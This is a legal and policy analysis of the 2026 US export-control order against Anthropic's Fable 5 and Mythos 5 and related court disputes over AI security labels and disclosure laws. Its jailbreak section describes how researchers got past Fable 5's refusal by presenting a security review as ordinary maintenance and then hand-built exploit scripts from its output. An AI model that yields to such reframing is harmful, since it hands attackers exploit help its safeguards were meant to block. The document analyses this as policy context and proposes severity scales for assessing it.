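Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters, while Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

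At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

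On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who called the order "a last resort after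 begging them for hours to work with us".

The partner was reportedly Amazon, and Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating a flaw in Fable 5. Officials therefore had good reason to take the warning seriously.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account on the night of the order. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that the jailbreak technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The statement called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the model's hacking abilities in general.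 Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock those abilities in general, and had not found one.

On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. Anthropic lists exploit development among the risky activities that Fable 5's filters should block, but it still described the episode as routine defensive work that the filters had been set to block out of caution.

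Both sides therefore agreed that Amazon had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about whether anything dangerous had come out.

### Katie Moussouris's review

Anthropic showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into scripts by hand in several further steps.

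Moussouris said the scripts tested whether a repair had worked. A script that triggers a flaw to check a repair can also show an attacker how to trigger it on an unrepaired system, so she and Sacks may have been describing much the same code. In her view, defenders need this help every day, and no developer could remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

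Her review is the best public evidence of what Amazon did, but it has limits. Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, although she says in an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was not paying her. Moussouris had also spent years helping to negotiate exemptions from the 2013 restrictions on "intrusion software" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Those restrictions were so broad that they covered ordinary defensive work. This work on the exemptions gave her relevant expertise and a reason to distrust the new order.

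More than a hundred security specialists eventually signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter is weak evidence about this particular jailbreak, though it is useful evidence of what other models could do.

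### Why the comparison with other models matters

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

If these results are right, the order did little to reduce the danger from the behaviour in the Amazon report, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model. Restricting a model can prevent only the harm that attackers could not do without it. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so a US order to Anthropic could not keep it from foreign attackers.

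Amazon used known or planted flaws, and Anthropic tested whether other models could handle the same ones. This comparison shows that the published results were unexceptional, but not how far the technique could go. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. A better test would have applied the technique to hard targets that only Mythos 5 could exploit, to see whether the filters still held. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it did not publish the number of attempts, the tools or the targets behind that statement.

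CAISI could have settled the question by testing the technique on several companies' models. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for Commerce. He told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was a job for other parts of Commerce and named CAISI. He did not describe any test CAISI had run before the order. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view weakens the case for the order.

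Officials reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. The government might object that a developer could always excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival, but that would be a good reason to restrict both. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

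Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. But Amazon's researchers would have got the same results whatever officials thought of Anthropic.

### The regulation Commerce cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

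The letter cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, said officials feared that such services could use the models. But as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* noted, the letter did not mention cybersecurity, the reason Sacks gave the public.

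Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two further problems. Section 744.22 covers specific countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. Commerce could reply that someone in Britain might pass access on to someone in China, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any product.

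Commerce also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had first completed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the act required. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not need the same sign-off from other departments that ordinary export licences do.

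### Is remote access an export?

Sending a model's weights abroad is fairly clearly an export. The "deemed export" rule also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce's strongest case would therefore have been for restricting foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warned that restricting them could shut out some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

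A customer sends a request to the model on Anthropic's computers and receives only the answer, not the weights or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and it said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to this kind of use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

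The government had two possible answers:

- **Distillation.** A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, so Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology little by little. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes it.
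- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for using a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

The second argument is stronger because an answer does reach the user. It would support a narrower order against particular outputs, but whether Anthropic was already blocking those outputs depends on its filters. The legal argument would then return to the Amazon report.

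Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot access at all. Even if he was right, Anthropic, deciding on a Friday evening, could hardly have risked criminal penalties to test his reading.

### What a court could have reviewed

The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review. A developer therefore cannot ask for ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, which would have been the most natural way to use Anthropic's comparison tests in court. *Loper Bright* is also less help than it seems, because the Supreme Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act's instructions to judges.

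Two kinds of claim remain, and the first is that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company argued that Commerce had no authority to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit said the company had to show a clear violation of the law and refused to suspend the listing. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such claims are available only when an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge could think Commerce had misread the word "export" and still find that its mistake did not meet that standard.

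The other is a constitutional claim, which courts will normally hear unless Congress has clearly barred it. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that a company forced to sell its wind farms on security grounds should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about a letter that gave no details. The government would have replied that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade, whereas Ralls already owned its wind farms. Even if the claim had succeeded, the government might have issued the same order after a fairer procedure.

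### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and negotiated instead of going to court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

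The government might have argued that Legion lacked standing because the order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had itself decided to cut off their access. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that fuel producers could challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, since lower fuel sales were a predictable result. Anthropic had no practical way to avoid the shutdown, so Legion could have argued that it too was a predictable result of the order.

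Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). It could have tried to continue, because a government that withdraws a disputed order must normally show that it is unlikely to repeat the conduct, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option open. But with access restored, Legion had little commercial reason to pay for a test case.

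### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless coding work more often. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that a fix would hurt defenders. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises closely resembled the cooperation that Executive Order 14409 had set out as voluntary ten days before the shutdown. Kessler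 told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate in this way.

The letter also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm was not neutral, because it represented Legion, but its description of the letter is accurate.

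The new filter does not show who was right about the original jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to fix even a harmless one, and the government could lift the order without admitting that it had overreacted. Commerce never had to produce its evaluation in court, and no judge decided whether it had enough evidence, whether using a chatbot from abroad is an export, or whether a rule about military intelligence can cover every foreign national.

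The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This order lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The written finding would have mattered more, because it would have given Anthropic a specific claim about the jailbreak that it could answer from the start.

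### A scale for jailbreak severity

After the order ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think it understates the risk, but may not lower it.

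| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if | Public evidence on Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond existing tools | Disputed: Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon, while Anthropic matched the results with weaker models |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | It found several flaws and produced exploit code for one |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need little skill or effort to use it | A simple request worked, but the researchers then did several steps by hand |
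| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain it | Press reports described it within days |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however simple or well known it is. Amazon's technique would probably get that rating if Anthropic's comparison tests are right, but it could rate much higher if Sacks was right. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, though they would still have needed someone to run a comparison that both trusted.

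The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe because, in this example, no other tool could find it. Today any scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would rate zero. An agency that used the scale would therefore have to repeat its comparison as other models improved, and a developer could reasonably ask it to lift an old restriction.

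*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, proposes a similar assessment but would have CAISI and the NSA run it. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. The assessment would also cover whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft does not score this separately. Government testing would avoid having a developer grade the flaws in its own product, although the developer would still want to see the results.

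Anthropic still describes its scale as an early draft and is asking for comments. The scale does not bind Commerce or specify what rating would justify taking a model off the market.

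## Classified AI benchmarks and court review of security labels

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a more formal way to judge what AI models can do in a cyberattack. The order requires tests but keeps them secret, so a developer may have to contest a result it cannot see. The developer's chances depend on how closely judges examine the evidence once officials invoke national security.

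### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They only have to consult NIST. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities alone, so a model would not qualify merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

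The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the order doesn't make clear whether this means setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical analysis of the order, assumes that the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model.

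Designation leads to a voluntary process in which the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get it early. As Just Security points out, the 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. Designation can also widen access to a model, because Trump told Homeland Security to help users such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate.

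The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval requirement, and it creates no rights that a court could enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the review could miss risks if 30 days is too short or if major developers decline to take part.

### The framework and the suit to obtain it

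The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it has not published the text. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The group sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

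The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

- **The framework** is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims that it is exempt on national security grounds, among others.
- **A draft executive order** on AI security dates from May. The government identified it as the record of its legal authority for the framework, and withheld it as privileged advice.
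- **The other 28 records** are messages to AI companies, naming trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November. Judges usually give considerable weight to officials' reasons for classifying a document, but they can read the document privately and order the release of any part that is not exempt. The government has a stronger case for withholding customer lists than for keeping its legal authority secret. The signed order cites no specific statute, so without the draft the public cannot tell whether the government thinks a specific statute supports the order.

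### Voluntary scheme or licence in practice

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. Protect Democracy's complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The order itself gives the government an answer, because a developer that ignores the process and releases its model breaks no rule in the order.

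Just Security accepts that Trump could not have imposed a licence without a statute, but argues that the largest developers have reasons to join the scheme anyway, because they gain official endorsement and a say in who gets the best models first. Smaller rivals may be left out. If that is right, the scheme could control the market without threats.

There is also some evidence of pressure on developers. They had seen from the Fable 5 order what could happen if they fell out with officials. The earliest message about cleared partners dates from 25 June, while that order was in force, so officials were already approving a model's early users five weeks before the framework was ready for anyone to join.

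This does not prove Allen's claim that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. No public record shows that a developer suffered for refusing to take part. The scheme's critics would have a much stronger case if officials punished a company for releasing a covered model without waiting.

### The case for secrecy

Keeping a test of hacking ability secret has advantages. The test may use software flaws that nobody has repaired, or techniques the NSA does not want to reveal. Secrecy also prevents leaked questions from inflating scores. A developer could aim just below a published threshold, and foreign spies could use published scores to identify the models most worth stealing. The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

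These reasons justify hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the general rules, such as how many attempts a model gets, whether evaluators switch off its safeguards and whether a developer can ask for a second test. CAISI keeps some benchmark questions private but publishes scores and settings, so partial disclosure is possible.

### Contesting a result that nobody has published

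The IQA does not cover secret scores, so a developer cannot use it to request a correction to one. If the NSA announced that a model had crossed the threshold, the developer could try to challenge the announcement, but the NSA might reply that it was a press release and therefore exempt. The scores behind the announcement would stay secret either way.

Classification also makes ordinary testing errors much harder to find. Suppose evaluators tested the wrong version of a model, or counted exploits that worked only because the test left out a browser's normal defences. A developer that saw the method could point out either error. A developer told only that its model was "covered" could run its own tests, but would not know what score to compare the results with.

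Officials could let a developer's cleared staff examine a classified result. Anthropic, for example, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A small start-up or a foreign developer would probably need someone else, such as a cleared independent assessor, to examine the result.

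### Could a court review a designation?

A determination by the NSA's director would probably be final, but it would have no direct legal consequences, because the developer of a covered model remains free to release it. A court would therefore probably refuse to review the determination, as the Fourth Circuit refused to review the EPA's report on secondhand smoke.

The answer could change if officials treated the designation as binding. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, had to decide whether a court could review a social media post in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government argued that nobody should take the ban literally because Hegseth had no power to impose it. Lin rejected this, reasoning that agencies could otherwise escape review by exceeding their authority. She found the post reviewable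 because Hegseth had demanded immediate compliance.

A developer could use the same argument if officials ordered it to hold back a covered model, whatever the framework is called. But the developer would need proof, and it would have less if officials made a private phone call instead of posting publicly. If another agency used the designation as a reason to refuse a contract, the developer could challenge that decision instead.

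### Xiaomi and Luokung

Once a security label has legal consequences, judges can ask what evidence supports it. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which barred Americans from buying its shares. The statute covered companies owned or controlled by China's military, government ministries or defence industry, and companies affiliated with the military or a ministry.

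The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI and on an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder, Lei Jun, for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras, in Washington, blocked the listing that March because he found that this was not substantial evidence of affiliation. Consumer electronics companies everywhere were investing in 5G and AI, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including leaders of an infant formula company. He also doubted that the security need was urgent, because the Pentagon had not used its listing power for almost two decades.

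In May, Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, on similar grounds. He read "affiliated" to require effective control or common ownership, so ordinary business ties with the Chinese state were not enough. Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, so the companies would probably win, but the cases were still undecided. The Pentagon soon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

The weakness in both cases was that the facts did not match the statute's wording. An AI developer could make the same objection if an agency used a high benchmark score as proof of a danger the benchmark did not measure.

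A company can also win on procedure and still carry the label. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, another company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. As Lin's order explains, the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let Hesai respond before listing it, unless it had a specific reason for urgency. But the appeals court left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. The right to see unclassified evidence would also do little for a developer if the decisive evidence were a classified score.

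### TikTok and predictions of harm

The government can act on a security risk before it causes harm. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the US market. TikTok argued that the government had no proof that China had used the app to obtain Americans' data. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, giving "substantial deference" to the government's prediction that China might use the app this way. The justices accepted this as a reasonable inference from how much data TikTok collected, China's power to demand it from ByteDance, and China's past efforts to gather data on Americans.

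The government had also submitted classified evidence, but the Court decided the case on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion because he thought secret evidence raised serious constitutional concerns. The case supports deference to predictions about AI, but gives little support to an agency whose only evidence is secret. Congress itself had also acted after a long investigation, whereas a single agency would designate an AI model.

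### The supply-chain label on Anthropic

Two courts can treat the same security claim very differently, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was about contract terms rather than a capability test. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally did so on 3 March.

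Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating the contract, gave the government's whole explanation in a four-page memo he wrote three days after Hegseth's order. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, that the model could not change by itself, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against these points. It dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

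The Pentagon had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September. The table draws on Lin's order and on accounts of the second ruling in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court.

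| Issue | Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulating how a system works, whatever the motive |
| Claude's refusals | At a health agency, the commercial version refused some requests, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | Built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted |
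| An Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation | Anthropic took no action and later said it had no objection | Part of a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use |
| Chance to respond | None before the label took effect | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |
| Reason for the label | Retaliation for public criticism | A contract term the Pentagon considered essential |

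The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the label largely because it required the Pentagon to prove less. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the second statute was about what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic openly restricts what Claude will do, so on that reading the company had supplied much of the evidence itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Anthropic would build unwanted limits into a later version.

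Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about hostile people who use deception. She has a good argument from the text, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning. The majority's best reply is that this statute covers any person, while the statute in Lin's case requires an adversary. That answers the claim that only foreign enemies can be a risk, but it does not show that motive is irrelevant.

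A filter that refuses requests for working exploits can help a developer show that a model is safe for the public. If the Pentagon wants those exploits, the majority's reading could make the same filter evidence that the developer is a supply-chain risk.

Lin also compared the Pentagon's claims with its conduct. The day after the Pentagon formally issued the label, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin cited news reports that the NSA later began using Anthropic's Mythos model. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but nothing in the record showed that he had. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext, though she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

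Her approach would help a developer whose model the government restricted as dangerous but kept using. The government could reply that it can safely use a hacking tool that would be dangerous if others had it. That reply would be stronger for a capability finding than it was in Anthropic's case, where the alleged danger was to the government itself.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has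 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The September ruling does not restore the label that Lin struck down.

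## Two lawsuits over what developers disclose

The NSA's scores are secret, so anyone outside government who wants evidence about a model depends mostly on what its developer publishes. Two California lawsuits are about that material. In the first, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wants to overturn a state law that makes developers describe their training data. In the second, four nonprofits are using developers' warnings to try to stop those developers from building more powerful models. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so the same business is the plaintiff in the first case and a defendant in the second.

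### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law takes its property, is too vague to follow, and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

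In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to AI Law Wiki's *News xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, predicted in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the court would rule later in the year. CAIDP also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, which weakens the claim that nobody can tell what the law requires.

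The claims about property and vagueness depend on the details of AB 2013. The free-speech claim could affect many more laws, depending on how strictly the judges review disclosure requirements. xAI wants strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, under which a state needs a compelling reason and must burden speech as little as possible. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Bernal applied an intermediate test and that California wants a more lenient one. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let states make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

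Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a brief for California, and LASST's Ben Rashkovich expects the state to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, also sided with California, arguing in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to pass such laws.

### What SB 53 and RAISE make developers produce

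A broad ruling for xAI could weaken laws that require evidence about dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must produce:

- a public framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident;
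- a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators;
- regular summaries for the state's emergency office of the risks from models they use internally;
- reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost up to $1 million.

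New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of that text with wording modelled on SB 53.

These laws are in one respect more open to a free-speech challenge than AB 2013, because a risk assessment is partly opinion, whereas a list of datasets is a statement of fact. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children, because it forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. In 2023, the same court stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on glyphosate, because most regulators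 did not think it caused cancer. A company that prolongs a scientific dispute over a hazard may therefore also gain a free-speech argument against having to mention the hazard.

California could reply that SB 53 leaves developers free to reach their own conclusions. Much of what they must publish is also factual, including which tests they ran and their scores. A court could uphold the duty to publish those facts even if it struck down the duty to assess risk. But Transformer warns that even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue, and each request for an injunction could interrupt disclosure while models improve.

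### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. Public Citizen is the group that sued OSHA over chromium. The nonprofits' lawyers are Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) and Jason Harrow, who wrote LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) against xAI.

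The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
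- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property.

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day the nonprofits filed. The other would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

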